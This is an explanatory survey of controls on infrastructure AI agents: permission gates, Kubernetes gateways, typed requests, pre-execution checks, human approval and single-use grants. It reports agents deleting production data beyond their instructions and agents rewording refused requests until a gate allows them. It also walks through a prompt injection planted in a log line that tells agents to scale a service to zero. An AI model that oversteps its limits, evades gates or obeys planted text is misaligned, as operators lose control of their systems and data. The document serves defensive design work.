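In the last row, only the clearance check could distinguish node 1 from node 3, because the tool and its impact are the same for both. The clearance service receives the tool's name, the details and the user's identity, and the engineer is probably entitled to drain either node. To refuse node 1, the service would also have to know that today's job concerns only node 3, perhaps from a maintenance record that the agent can't edit. The formula allows a rule that checks this, but somebody has to write it.

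KAIJU also hides the reason for a refusal. The model learns only that the step failed, which prevents it from rewording the request repeatedly until the gate allows it. One drawback is that KAIJU responds to failures by trying other tools, and Yang and colleagues found that failures push models towards more powerful ones. The gate checks these new attempts too, so this is safe as long as every route passes through it. But anyone who wants to know why a repair stopped will have to look in the logs.

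Guerin and Guerin report that the gate adds less than a millisecond to a call. They measured speed and how many tasks the system completed, but did not test the gate against attacks. They also acknowledge that KAIJU is weaker with shells, because it has to match each command against known patterns to judge its impact, which reintroduces the difficulty that narrow tools avoid.

### A cluster the agent cannot reach directly

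A gate can't control an agent that can go around it. In Kubernetes, every change to a cluster goes through the API server, and an agent with a network connection and a valid token could send requests to it directly. Podala Narasimha's design blocks that connection by letting the agent contact only a name-lookup service, the AI model and a gateway.

The gateway identifies the agent and the person it works for. It checks each tool call, including its details, against written rules and holds any call that needs approval. If the call passes, a separate tool server carries it out using credentials that the agent never holds. The API server then applies its own rules to requests from agents. It refuses to delete a running service, reduce one to zero copies or change the cluster's system areas. These rules overlap with the gateway's so that one badly configured rule does not leave the cluster exposed.

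The paper follows one attack through the design. An attacker who controls a program in the cluster uses a log line to instruct any agent that reads it to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. The reader agent passes this on as quoted text. If the planner follows the instruction anyway, the gateway rejects the request, and if someone has misconfigured the gateway, the API server rejects it.

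How much the agent may do alone depends on the kind of action and on where it takes place:

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read logs, measurements and settings | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely |
| Propose: open a pull request or prepare a dry run | Runs freely | Runs freely | Runs freely, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
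| Act: change something directly | Runs freely | Runs, and a person is notified | Waits for approval |
| Destroy: delete something | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

In production, the agent can't delete anything directly, even with a person's approval. It has to propose the deletion as a pull request, which leaves a record and gives someone time to read it, so a tired engineer can't approve a deletion with one click. In staging, the agent needs approval to delete anything. The PocketOS agent guessed that it was deleting only a staging volume, and under these tiers it would have had to ask even if it had guessed correctly.

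Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and describes the evaluation as analytical. The paper proposes experiments that would add the layers one at a time and record how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes and how many approvals people must give. Until somebody runs them, the case for this design rests on its logic and on the long use of its components in ordinary cloud security.

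### What the limits cost

Somebody has to configure every new capability, and it is easy to get this wrong. Podala Narasimha's sample rules list cordoning as an action a person can approve in production. Cordoning is the first half of a drain, and it stops new work from landing on a node. But the rules allow such an action only if the request names a namespace, a labelled section of the cluster, that belongs to the agent, and Kubernetes nodes don't belong to any namespace. Under these rules, a plain request to cordon node 3 would fail, and the engineer would never be asked to approve it. Podala Narasimha calls the rules illustrative, and an administrator could fix this one in minutes. But if the disk were failing at night, the engineer would first have to work out why the agent was stuck.

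The smallest set of permissions that a task needs can also be unclear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had more than one minimal set, and the alternatives always authorised different operations. Having a model choose the permissions does not yet solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it did not.

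Tight limits hinder legitimate repairs. Blocking most network traffic, for example, stops an agent from looking up documentation. Assaraf says that requiring approval for every action involving production becomes too strict faster than any other rule, because it prevents even basic investigation and makes agents nearly useless during an incident. Parkinson and colleagues expect that when limits are too narrow, users who face repeated requests for more access will grant it broadly to get on with their work, which would defeat the limits.

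Some harmful actions are within the rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which presents a permission system for agents, calls access control "necessary but insufficient". Access control can confine an agent to permitted actions, but it can't ensure that the agent picks the right one. An agent that is allowed to restart a service could do so at the wrong moment. Yan's figures point to a related gap, since most of the security rules that developers wrote had no ready-made control to enforce them.

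Defenders of fixed limits reply that these drawbacks are easier to accept than the risks of having no such limits. People notice a blocked repair at once and can carry it out by hand, whereas a deleted database may be gone for good. Strict limits on changes also need not affect most of an agent's work. The Amazon agent that investigates alarms, for example, does little except read data. Podala Narasimha suggests starting with an agent that can only observe and propose changes in production, then permitting types of change one at a time as evidence of its reliability builds up.

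Limits can also be flexible without giving the agent control over them. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget, and more powerful permissions use more of it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The deduction also grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the agent already has one of these three, and by 3 if it has two. The agent can't borrow the third. If it uses up its budget, its permissions return to the starting set and it has to ask the owner.

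Under this scheme, an agent could get half an hour's permission to drain node 3 without keeping that permission overnight. The researchers have not yet tested how well the scheme works. It still depends on the owner choosing a sensible maximum before anyone knows what the repair will involve.

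## The case for structured requests and checks before anything runs

An agent confined to a few safe tools can still pick the wrong target, so many advocates of fixed limits also want the agent to submit each change as a structured request, which software checks against the live system before the change is made. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* argues that safe autonomy starts with a formal list of possible actions. Each organisation then has to divide the list into low-risk and high-risk actions, and enforce that division in policy rather than in the prompt.

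### Why a form is easier to check than a command

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls rules meant to restrict a shell command's arguments "fragile", because the same command can take many forms. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. An agent could also write a harmful script and then run it with a harmless-looking command. Fokou (2026) acknowledges that the action-checking system in *PARALLAX* examines the command that starts a script but not the script itself.

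A free-text request such as "take the bad node out of service" is even harder for software to check, because something, usually another AI model, must first work out which node is bad.

A typed request avoids this by having a fixed set of fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. For the drain of node 3, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | drain_node |
| Target | production / node-3 |
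| Parameters | time limit: 10 minutes; force: no |
| Expected current state | node-3 record at version 812; working copies on node-1 and node-2 |
| Reason | failing disk, ticket 4417 |

Software can look up every value except the reason, and even for the reason it can confirm that ticket 4417 exists and concerns node 3. The expected state is especially useful because it records the information the agent used, which software can compare with the cluster's current state. The form has to be specific, though, because one with a single field called "command" would be as hard to check as a shell.

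### The checks in order

The request then goes through eight steps:

| Step | For node 3 | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Every field is filled in, and the target is one name | A missing field, or a pattern that matches several nodes | The wrong name in the right format |
| Target | The production cluster has a node-3 | A misspelt or invented name | The name of another real node |
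| Values | The time limit is within bounds and "force" is off | An extreme or forbidden setting | A permitted setting that doesn't suit this fault |
| Dry run | The diff lists what the drain would change | Side effects the agent did not mention | Effects that appear only under real traffic |
| Policy | The rules allow this drain at this hour | A forbidden change | A permitted but unwise change |
| Current state | Nodes 1 and 2 are healthy, and node 3's record is still at version 812 | Outdated information | A fault that starts a moment later |
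| Execution | The cluster carries out the drain | A conflict that the cluster itself detects | A drain that succeeds although its reply gets lost |
| Result | Node 3 is empty and the service is healthy | An incomplete drain, or a service that got worse | Damage that takes longer to appear |

The quick tests come first, so a misspelt name never reaches the dry run. The dry run produces a diff, a list of what the change would alter in the system. If another team runs the only copy of its service on node 3, that service appears in the diff even though it isn't in the agent's request. The policy check comes after the dry run so that its rules can use the diff, for instance to refuse any drain that would remove a service's last copy.

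The test of current state should run as late as possible, because its result can go out of date. Checking the version number alone is not enough, since node 3's record may not change when node 1 goes down, so the test must also count the working copies. The cluster must count them at the same instant as it makes the change, as He and Yu's example of two simultaneous drains showed.

Checking the result requires a definition of "healthy". *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict one. A service is healthy if its slowest 1% of responses take no more than 20% longer than before the fault and fewer than 1% of requests fail, in three consecutive checks ten seconds apart. If a reply gets lost, the same check can show whether the drain worked, before the agent tries again.

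### A well-formed request for the wrong node

Now suppose the agent enters node-1 by mistake. The format is valid, the node exists and the settings are allowed. The dry run shows an ordinary drain. The policy check passes because two copies would remain, on nodes 2 and 3, and the test of current state passes because the copy on node 3 still works. The cluster then removes a healthy machine and leaves the service depending on the failing disk. As with KAIJU's clearance check, only a trusted record of which node the job concerns would catch the error.

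Experiments confirm that a valid format is weak evidence that a request is right. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested small models on a standard set of tool-calling tasks, with and without software that forces the output into a valid format. For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, so forcing the format made no difference, and both got about 45% of the calls wrong. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but forcing the format would not catch the ones they did make.

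Agents may not notice such errors either. For *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one. Of 516 runs that had ended correctly without the change, 286 ended incorrectly with it. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error in a test on security alerts. The agent can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and other software checks the choice and writes the command. The agent proposed 41 actions, of which 36 were correct. In one of the five wrong proposals, it took the target from the wrong part of the alert. The value did not have the format of a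 process number, so the validator would have rejected it, but the number of a different process would have passed the format check.

In the other four, the alerts were about misuse of a valid account, but the agent proposed blocking a network address instead of disabling the user. Those requests were valid, and the researchers count them as contained because blocking an address is on the permitted list. That limits the harm, but an intruder with a working account could log in from another address. Every action in the test needed manual approval, and none ran.

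### Simulating the consequences

Cai and colleagues tried to measure what each layer of checking adds. They injected five kinds of fault into a small social network used as a test application, running each fault 100 times. When a model's repairs ran directly, the application recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working. Restricting the model to five typed actions raised recovery to 78% and cut this collateral damage to 14.2%. Their full system, GuardedAct, also simulates each action on a copy of the application and sends the riskier ones to a person. It raised recovery to 87.4% and cut collateral damage to 5.2%, while adding about eight seconds per action. People had to review 35% of the actions, so the last improvement isn't due to software alone.

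GuardedAct calculates an action's blast radius, *B*, from the services that depend on the target, up to three steps away. For each one it multiplies the service's share of traffic by the fraction of the simulated period in which the service is degraded, then adds up the results. It combines *B* with a score for how easily people can undo that type of action, *r*:

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

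*B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. By default, an action runs without review if its confidence is at least 0.6. Draining has an *r* of 0.20, so a drain runs without review only if its blast radius is at most half of *B*max.

The formula has two weaknesses. Because it compares an action with the worst alternative, a harmful drain can pass if the agent has also proposed something much worse. Returning to an earlier configuration has an *r* of 0.90, so its confidence never falls below 0.9 and it always runs, however many services it would disrupt. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action on the wrong service can also run automatically if it looks safe in the simulation.

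### Repairing a request instead of only blocking it

Blocking a bad request prevents harm but leaves the work undone. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a layer that can revise an agent's proposed action as well as approve, block or escalate it, and that logs each decision. They tested it on business transactions, not infrastructure.

An AI seller running on GPT-5.4 negotiated with 50 simulated buyers designed to cause trouble. The asking price started at 180, and the seller was not allowed to go below 90. Some buyers invented personal crises to push the price below that minimum. Others asked for bank details or sent fake system messages to obtain refunds. The seller gave its actions as JSON, a text format with named fields, so software could check them against the limits. If the seller offered 85, the software changed the offer to 90 and the negotiation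 continued.

The layer reduced the share of negotiations in which the seller took at least one unsafe action from 88% to 0%. Valid success, meaning an agreement that broke no rules, rose from 12% to 96%. The share of negotiations that ended in any agreement barely changed, from 94% to 96%, so the layer mainly turned bad deals into acceptable ones. Because the layer blocks the same kinds of violation that the experiment counts, the fall to 0% is less informative than the rise in valid success. A layer that blocked everything would also have eliminated unsafe actions, but its valid success rate would have been zero.

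In a separate run, the researchers compared six versions of the seller to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | Negotiations with a violation | Valid success | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Rules written in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Separate checker that only allows or blocks | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
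| The layer without repair | 0% | 60% | 8.54 |
| The full layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

Written rules did not help. Blocking eliminated the violations, but about four in ten negotiations then ended without a deal, and the average negotiation took more than eight rounds. Repair restored most of the lost deals. The layer and ToolGuard, an existing system that turns policy documents into checking code, both prevented every violation, but only 60% of negotiations reached a valid agreement with ToolGuard, compared with all of them with the layer. ToolGuard allowed one retry after each refusal, and 34 of the 37 retries failed.

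This kind of repair suits prices better than servers. If a price of 85 is too low, 90 is an obvious substitute, but no other node is an obvious substitute for a forbidden one. Software that changed "node-1" to "node-2" would drain a machine nobody had asked it to drain. For most infrastructure requests, it is safer to refuse and explain why, so that the agent can correct the request itself. Even with prices, the uncontrolled seller did slightly better than the one bound by the fixed rule when the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum was narrow.

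### When a check blocks harmless actions

Checks also have a false block rate, the share of harmless actions they stop. Fokou measured this by sending actions directly to Parallax's checking software, without an agent. The test used 50 legitimate actions, such as editing files, installing packages and sending email, and 280 attacks. The software applies written rules first, then a list of dangerous patterns and a small trained classifier. It refers some actions to a second AI model and, if necessary, to a person.

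In the default setting, Parallax blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. At maximum security, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions (36%).

The classifier caused 14 of those 18 false blocks. It was trained on about 16,000 pieces of text, labelled for whether they contained a prompt injection, and scored 98.8% on similar text it had not seen. But in Parallax it had to classify actions, which include file contents, email bodies and web requests. It labelled ordinary actions as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the confidence threshold for blocking would not have helped. The second AI model caused the other four. To make it harder to manipulate, it is given only the action and not the task, so it sometimes blocks unusual commands that are legitimate. The written rules and the pattern list blocked nothing legitimate in either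 setting.

To avoid the classifier's mistakes, the default setting sends seven types of action straight to the second model, including all the types the classifier had misjudged. Zero blocks out of 50 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Fokou also added rules after early tests revealed gaps, so the results for attacks probably overstate the system's performance. The legitimate actions tested were everyday development work. Emergency repairs on live systems look more like attacks because they involve restarting, diverting and deleting things, so a team should test its checks on its own past repairs before relying on those checks.

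### What a refusal should tell the agent

When an agent's call is refused, whether through a false block or an honest mistake, the agent needs to know what to change. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in a refusal. The first is only a notice that the call is invalid. The second also names the faulty field and what belongs there, and the third adds the permitted values and a hint. The paper's pilot can't show how much the detail helps, because the tiny model it used completed no tasks under any condition. Strict formats reduced the model's malformed calls, but not its valid, unhelpful ones.

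In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that guides agents through company policies, a refusal must include the missing condition and the exact next step that would meet it. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes rules do this in one line: "agents may not delete workloads; open a GitOps PR instead". A GitOps PR is a pull request that changes the cluster once somebody accepts it. For node 3, a useful refusal might tell the agent that node 1 has been down since 14:05, that the drain would leave one copy where the policy requires two, and that it should resubmit once node 1 is healthy.

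KAIJU, by contrast, hides the reason for a refusal so that the agent can't keep rewording its request. That danger is greater with shell commands, which an agent can rewrite endlessly, than with a five-field form. But if a refusal lists the other nodes as permitted targets, an agent trying to finish the job might drain one of them. It is safer for the refusal to say what has to change before node 3 can be drained. If no correction would be acceptable, the refusal should tell the agent to stop. Podala Narasimha also proposes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated refusals.

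### When strict formats only add work

A structured request format is worth having if software checks something in it. Otherwise, the extra structure gives the agent more ways to fail. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks, using equivalent tools organised in different ways. Combining all the tools in a subject area into one large tool reduced the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points among the nine open models. Small changes, such as reordering a tool's arguments, made little difference.

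Success rates fell the most with formats that spread one action over several calls. In one, the agent had to open a transaction, enter each argument in a separate call and then commit. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28%, although the newest open models handled this format. Such procedures can be useful for auditing, but a single form with all the fields gives the checks the same information. In some failures, the model chose the right action but wrote it in a form the software rejected. A sentence of explanation sometimes fixed this. When Qwen3-4B had to look up each tool's arguments before using it, one sentence about the procedure raised its success rate from 7% to 52%.

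The way software enforces a format also affects accuracy. Verma used school mathematics problems to compare asking a model for JSON with preventing it from producing anything else. Asking raised or lowered accuracy by a few points. Enforcement lowered it by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A team whose model loses accuracy this way can let it write freely and reject invalid requests afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that about 100 of a team's own tasks are enough to rank alternative formats for a given model fairly reliably.

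Reading logs rarely needs a form with an expected state and a dry run, because it changes nothing. Unfamiliar faults are harder to handle with a fixed list of actions. GuardedAct offers five actions, and Koutidis and colleagues use a list that favours containing a problem over fixing its cause. They acknowledge that installing a patch or reversing a configuration change would require either a longer list or a person's approval.

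## The case for human approval of consequential actions

An engineer who had asked an agent to drain node 3 would probably notice if it asked to drain node 1 instead. The automatic checks passed that request because they had no record of which machine had the failing disk. Advocates of human approval want to keep the limits and checks, and also have a person approve any action with serious consequences before an agent takes it.

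### What a person adds

People know things that nobody has entered into a system. A big customer may be giving a demonstration at nine tomorrow, or the only colleague who can restore the service may be on a flight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that better models will not solve this problem, because no model can work out a fact missing from everything it reads. It reviews 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and cites an experiment in which letting coding agents ask the user questions improved task success by up to 74%.

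That experiment is better evidence for having agents ask people questions than for having them request approval. An engineer who sees the prompt "Drain node 3?" will mention the demonstration only if they happen to think of it.

A person can also refuse an action that no rule covers, such as deleting the storage volume at PocketOS. Wang and colleagues add that people who approve an action state their intent directly, whereas a second AI model has to infer it. An attacker who can mislead the agent with planted text may be able to mislead the second model the same way.

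Approval also makes someone answerable for the decision. New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NZ, and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the *Joint Guidance* on agents. According to the news site CyberScoop, the guidance calls for a person to sign off on high-impact actions and makes the system's designers responsible for deciding which actions those are. An agent that classified its own requests could label a deletion as routine.

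Some companies also separate the person who requests a change from the person who approves it. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer can ask the Azure SRE Agent for a fix, but only an administrator can approve it. In the Kiro case at AWS, however, the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, although a change like theirs would normally require it, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

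Wang and colleagues also point out that 15 of the 21 products ask for approval while the agent is working, and that none relies on software that compares each action with the user's original request. This is weaker support than their other arguments. Approval prompts are easy to build, so their popularity is weak evidence of how many accidents they prevent. OpenAI's documentation also now mentions an automatic reviewer for Codex, one of the 21 products. The review itself calls current forms of human participation "broken", mainly because they require so much attention.

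### How a run pauses and resumes

An agent cannot simply wait in the middle of a command while someone finishes lunch. The software around it has to stop the run, save it and continue later from the same point. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's toolkit for building agents. The developer first marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only for certain requests. If the drain tool is marked, a request for node 3 goes through four steps:

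1. The model requests the drain. The software records a pending approval and does not run the tool.
2. The run stops and hands the company's application a list of pending approvals, along with the saved state of the run.
3. The application shows the request to a person and records the answer.
4. The application passes the state back, and the run continues. If the person approved, the drain goes ahead. If not, the model receives a refusal, which can include the reviewer's reason.

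The application can keep the saved state in a database for as long as the review takes, without leaving a server running. If developers update the agent in the meantime, the new version may not be able to read the old state. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* therefore recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old software installed. The toolkit also lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run. An engineer who chose this option when approving the drain of node 3 would not be asked to approve a later drain of node 1.

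According to its manual, *Human-in-the-loop*, LangChain, another widely used toolkit, lets the reviewer approve a request, edit it, reject it or respond with text. The text response is for tools that ask the user a question, and the model treats it as a successful result. If a reviewer used it to type "no, leave node 3 alone", the agent might therefore treat the drain as having succeeded.

The manual also warns that LangChain can run a tool after a reviewer has refused it. LangChain applies the rule for whether a call needs approval once before the pause and again when the run resumes. If the second result is that no approval is needed, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject". For example, if a rule requires approval only at night, the agent could ask at 5 a.m., the engineer could refuse at 9 a.m., and the drain would still go ahead because it is now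 daytime. The manual tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call.

Products for live infrastructure already include an approval step, but customers still have to check which actions it covers. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent shows Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so it can send an email or post a message without approval. Microsoft recommends review for production incidents, but a new incident response plan lets the agent act without approval by default.

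### Choices in designing an approval request

Wang and colleagues compare approval systems by what triggers a request, how much it covers, what the reviewer sees and which answers are possible:

| Choice | Options they found |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every action; leaving a sandbox; a high estimated risk; a match with a list of dangerous commands; a rule the user wrote; low confidence on the agent's part |
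| Coverage | One command; a batch of related actions; a whole plan; everything in a session |
| What the reviewer sees | A bare question; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a diff; an outline of the plan; a summary that opens into more detail |
| Possible answers | Allow or deny; allow and remember; edit the request; approve with comments; grades between allowing and denying, such as a warning or an extra identity check |

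Most products ask for approval one command at a time and show little more than the command's text. More informative displays, such as a diff for a file edit or an outline for a whole plan, usually come with rarer requests. This is a poor match for infrastructure work, where a short command can do a lot of damage without looking dangerous, as with the command that emptied the Supabase database, which looked like a comparison.

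Engineers are interrupted less often when each approval covers more steps. For example, an engineer could approve a whole plan to drain node 3, wait for the new disk and bring the node back, instead of approving each command. But if the drain stalls, it may be unclear whether the plan allows the agent to delete the remaining copies. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when the code is finished. Similarly, the agent working on node 3 could ask again before taking any step that was not in the plan.

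Products also reduce approval requests by remembering answers. Each "always allow" adds to what the agent can do without asking, and Wang and colleagues found that users rarely reverse these permissions. Another method is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to leave. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Sandboxing helps less with a drain, because the agent has to leave the sandbox to change a live cluster.

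The review favors a system that asks for human approval only for risky actions. RTBAS, a research system of this kind, stopped every targeted attack in its tests while reducing useful work by 2%. No product covered in the review had adopted it.

### Which actions should wait for a person

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without bounds. People should review only the decisions that their judgement might change.

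AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run but the agent's operators are notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Draining node 3 is reversible, but it leaves the service with no spare copy, so a cautious team would put it in the tier that requires approval.

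The two AWS documents differ on small changes. The security guidance lets the agent read without approval but recommends one reviewer for low-risk changes. It suggests stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel, for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. An agent could restart a web server that stores no data without approval under the three-tier scheme, but would have to wait for a reviewer under the security guidance. A team that followed the security guidance could easily produce the flood of approval requests that AWS warns about.

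AWS recommends using fixed rules, not an AI model, to set an action's final tier. A planted sentence that describes a deletion as routine maintenance could mislead a model that reads the same ticket as the agent. The rules can consider the action's type and target, the time of day, and recent anomalies. Automatic checks should also remove forbidden requests before human review, so that reviewers see only the uncertain ones.

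A reviewer who sees only the proposed command has little information with which to judge it. AWS recommends that the approval request also include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. Because this can be too long for a notification, the security guidance suggests saving it before sending the request and letting the reviewer open it on the page with the approval buttons.

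For routine work, AWS accepts standing approvals, in which a person approves a type of operation once and the agent can then run matching operations without asking again. AWS says each approval should be tied to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and that teams should be able to revoke it. For example, a standing approval could cover restarts of one named test server, but not all future restarts.

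To find candidates for automation, Microsoft suggests that a team review the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let the agent act alone on the kinds the team has consistently approved. But a tired reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful reviewer who sees only good proposals. Before removing the approval step, the team would need to check whether the approved actions worked.

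### When nobody answers

Approval also fails if the reviewer is unavailable. In the AWS design, the workflow pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application, which returns it with the reviewer's decision. If no decision arrives in time, the request moves to a second reviewer or a manager. If that person doesn't answer either, the usual fallback is to block the action. OpenAI similarly advises that agents doing cybersecurity work should "fail closed" if a review times out.

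Blocking an action until someone approves it is a sensible default for deletions, which can usually wait until morning, but it is less clearly safe for repairs. If nobody approves draining a node with a faulty disk, the disk may fail overnight and take down a copy of the service without warning. Each type of action therefore needs its own time limit and fallback, chosen by someone who has considered what happens if the agent does nothing.

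Approving an action in advance is one way to avoid waking anyone. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a pass that records a short-lived approval for one exact action and the conditions under which it applies. When the agent is ready to act, a gate checks only that the request still matches and that the pass is unused and still valid. An engineer going off shift could therefore approve draining node 3 without approving drains in general. Changing the target would require a new approval.

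Approvals can also become outdated while the agent works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a call acceptable as a task's first step may no longer be acceptable as its fiftieth. An expiry time helps only partly, because the task may finish, or the user may change the instructions, before the permission expires. Asking again at every change would bring back approval fatigue, so the paper reserves human confirmation for high-consequence actions.

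### Why an approval must cover one exact action

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. If an agent writes "reply yes to continue" in a chat, anyone who can post there can answer. Moving the question to the engineer's phone solves that problem, but if the agent wrote the question, the engineer is approving the agent's description of the action. A one-time code doesn't fix this, since it contains nothing about what the engineer agreed to.

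The text-message or email confirmations that Crane wanted would meet the first condition if the agent could not read the messages. To meet the second, Railway would have to write the message itself, name the production volume in it, and delete only that volume if the recipient approved.

He and Yu designed KedgeFlow to prevent three ways of misusing a genuine approval:

| Failure | Example | KedgeFlow's defence |
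|---|---|---|
| Changed parameters | The agent gets approval to drain a test node, then submits a production database node | A gateway compares the request with the signed approval |
| Reuse | Two tasks present the same approval at the same moment | Both must claim it in a shared record, and only one can succeed |
| Repetition after a lost reply | A drain times out, so the agent sends it again | The approval stays used even if nobody knows whether the drain worked |

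The process starts by freezing the agent's request, including its node name and expected record version. Trusted software checks the frozen request against policy and evidence, which can include a person's review. A claim of approval in the agent's own text does not count. If the request passes, a separate service signs a grant, which is a permission that covers only that request and expires after a set time. The grant also identifies the particular machine, so it is not valid for a replacement with the same name.

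The agent then presents the grant to the gateway, which can obtain credentials for the cluster. The gateway checks the caller and every detail of the request, then marks the single-use grant as used. It obtains a credential for the target only after completing these steps. It then checks again that the policy is current and sends the request. The target makes the change only if the node's record is still at the expected version.

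How much this last check protects depends on the target. Protection is strongest when the target tests the condition and makes the change in a single step. With some other targets, the gateway can test the condition just before sending the request, which leaves a short gap in which the condition could change. With the rest, the gateway can only observe the result afterwards.

KedgeFlow marks the grant as used before sending anything to prevent a second attempt from going through by accident. The drawback is that a network failure can use up an approval without any change taking place. The grant stays used even if the gateway later receives confirmation that nothing happened, and a new attempt needs a fresh grant. Teams also have to be careful with backups, since restoring an old copy of the shared record could make used grants valid again.

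Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* similarly argues that after a large outage, people should establish what happened before agents take any high-impact action. It discusses an outage that disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checks. No agent was involved, but the article warns that an agent resuming unfinished work as soon as the connection returns might repeat an order that had already gone through.

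### What the KedgeFlow tests found

He and Yu tested the single-use rule by having 32 or 128 clients try to claim the same allowance at once. The clients made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances. Exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded, and the shared record rejected the other 6,478. When 32 calls carrying the same grant reached the gateway at once, the target changed once.

Another test simulated a lost reply: the target made the change but returned an error, so the gateway recorded the outcome as unknown. When the agent tried again with a new request number, the gateway refused. The gateway also rejected requests whose target or parameters the agent had altered after approval, and these rejections did not use up the grant.

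The tests show that the mechanism works on a small scale. They ran on one workstation against a mock target, with scripts standing in for the agent and the approval process. They did not include a crash of the shared record. A real company would also have to find every other credential that would let an agent bypass the gateway.

In one test, the researchers deliberately used a policy that was too permissive. The system issued a valid grant for an undesirable drain, and the drain went ahead. Similarly, if an engineer approved a drain of node 1 by mistake, KedgeFlow would make sure the agent drained node 1 and nothing else.

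### Two sensible approvals that cause an outage

Automatic checks can approve two node drains that are safe separately but not together, and human reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose one engineer approves draining node 3 to replace its disk, and a minute later another approves draining node 1 for an upgrade. Both are right that the service can run without one of its copies, but the two drains together remove two copies, which is more than it can lose.

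None of KedgeFlow's defences against misuse would stop this. Neither agent has changed its request or reused a grant, and the version check covers only the node that each agent wants to drain. A third engineer reviewing either request would probably have approved it too.

He and Yu say that preventing this requires shared reservations. Approving the first drain would reserve the one copy the service can spare, and the second request would wait until node 3 was back. If the reply to the first drain got lost, the reservation would have to stay until someone knew the outcome. KedgeFlow does not yet include shared reservations. A Kubernetes disruption budget could hold back the second drain, but two approvals could still conflict over something the budget does not cover, such as a shared database or a network link.

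### Recording what the reviewer saw

If an approved node drain causes an outage, investigators need to know whether Alice, who approved it, saw that node 1 was already down. A log entry that reads "approved by Alice at 14:05" doesn't show this. Two designs from 2026 record the evidence along with the decision and check that record before the action runs.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, save a fixed copy of the evidence that their system shows the reviewer. It goes into a ledger to which software can add entries but not change old ones. The record also contains the reviewer's identity, the policy version and the version of the software that displayed the evidence, so that someone can later reconstruct the screen. A separate program holds the credential for the final action and verifies four things before using it:

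- The steps that the agent actually took include the required approval.
- The approval used the policy and ledger state fixed at the start.
- The item about to go live is identical to the one approved.
- Any decision that did not come from a fresh human review meets the rules for reuse or automation.

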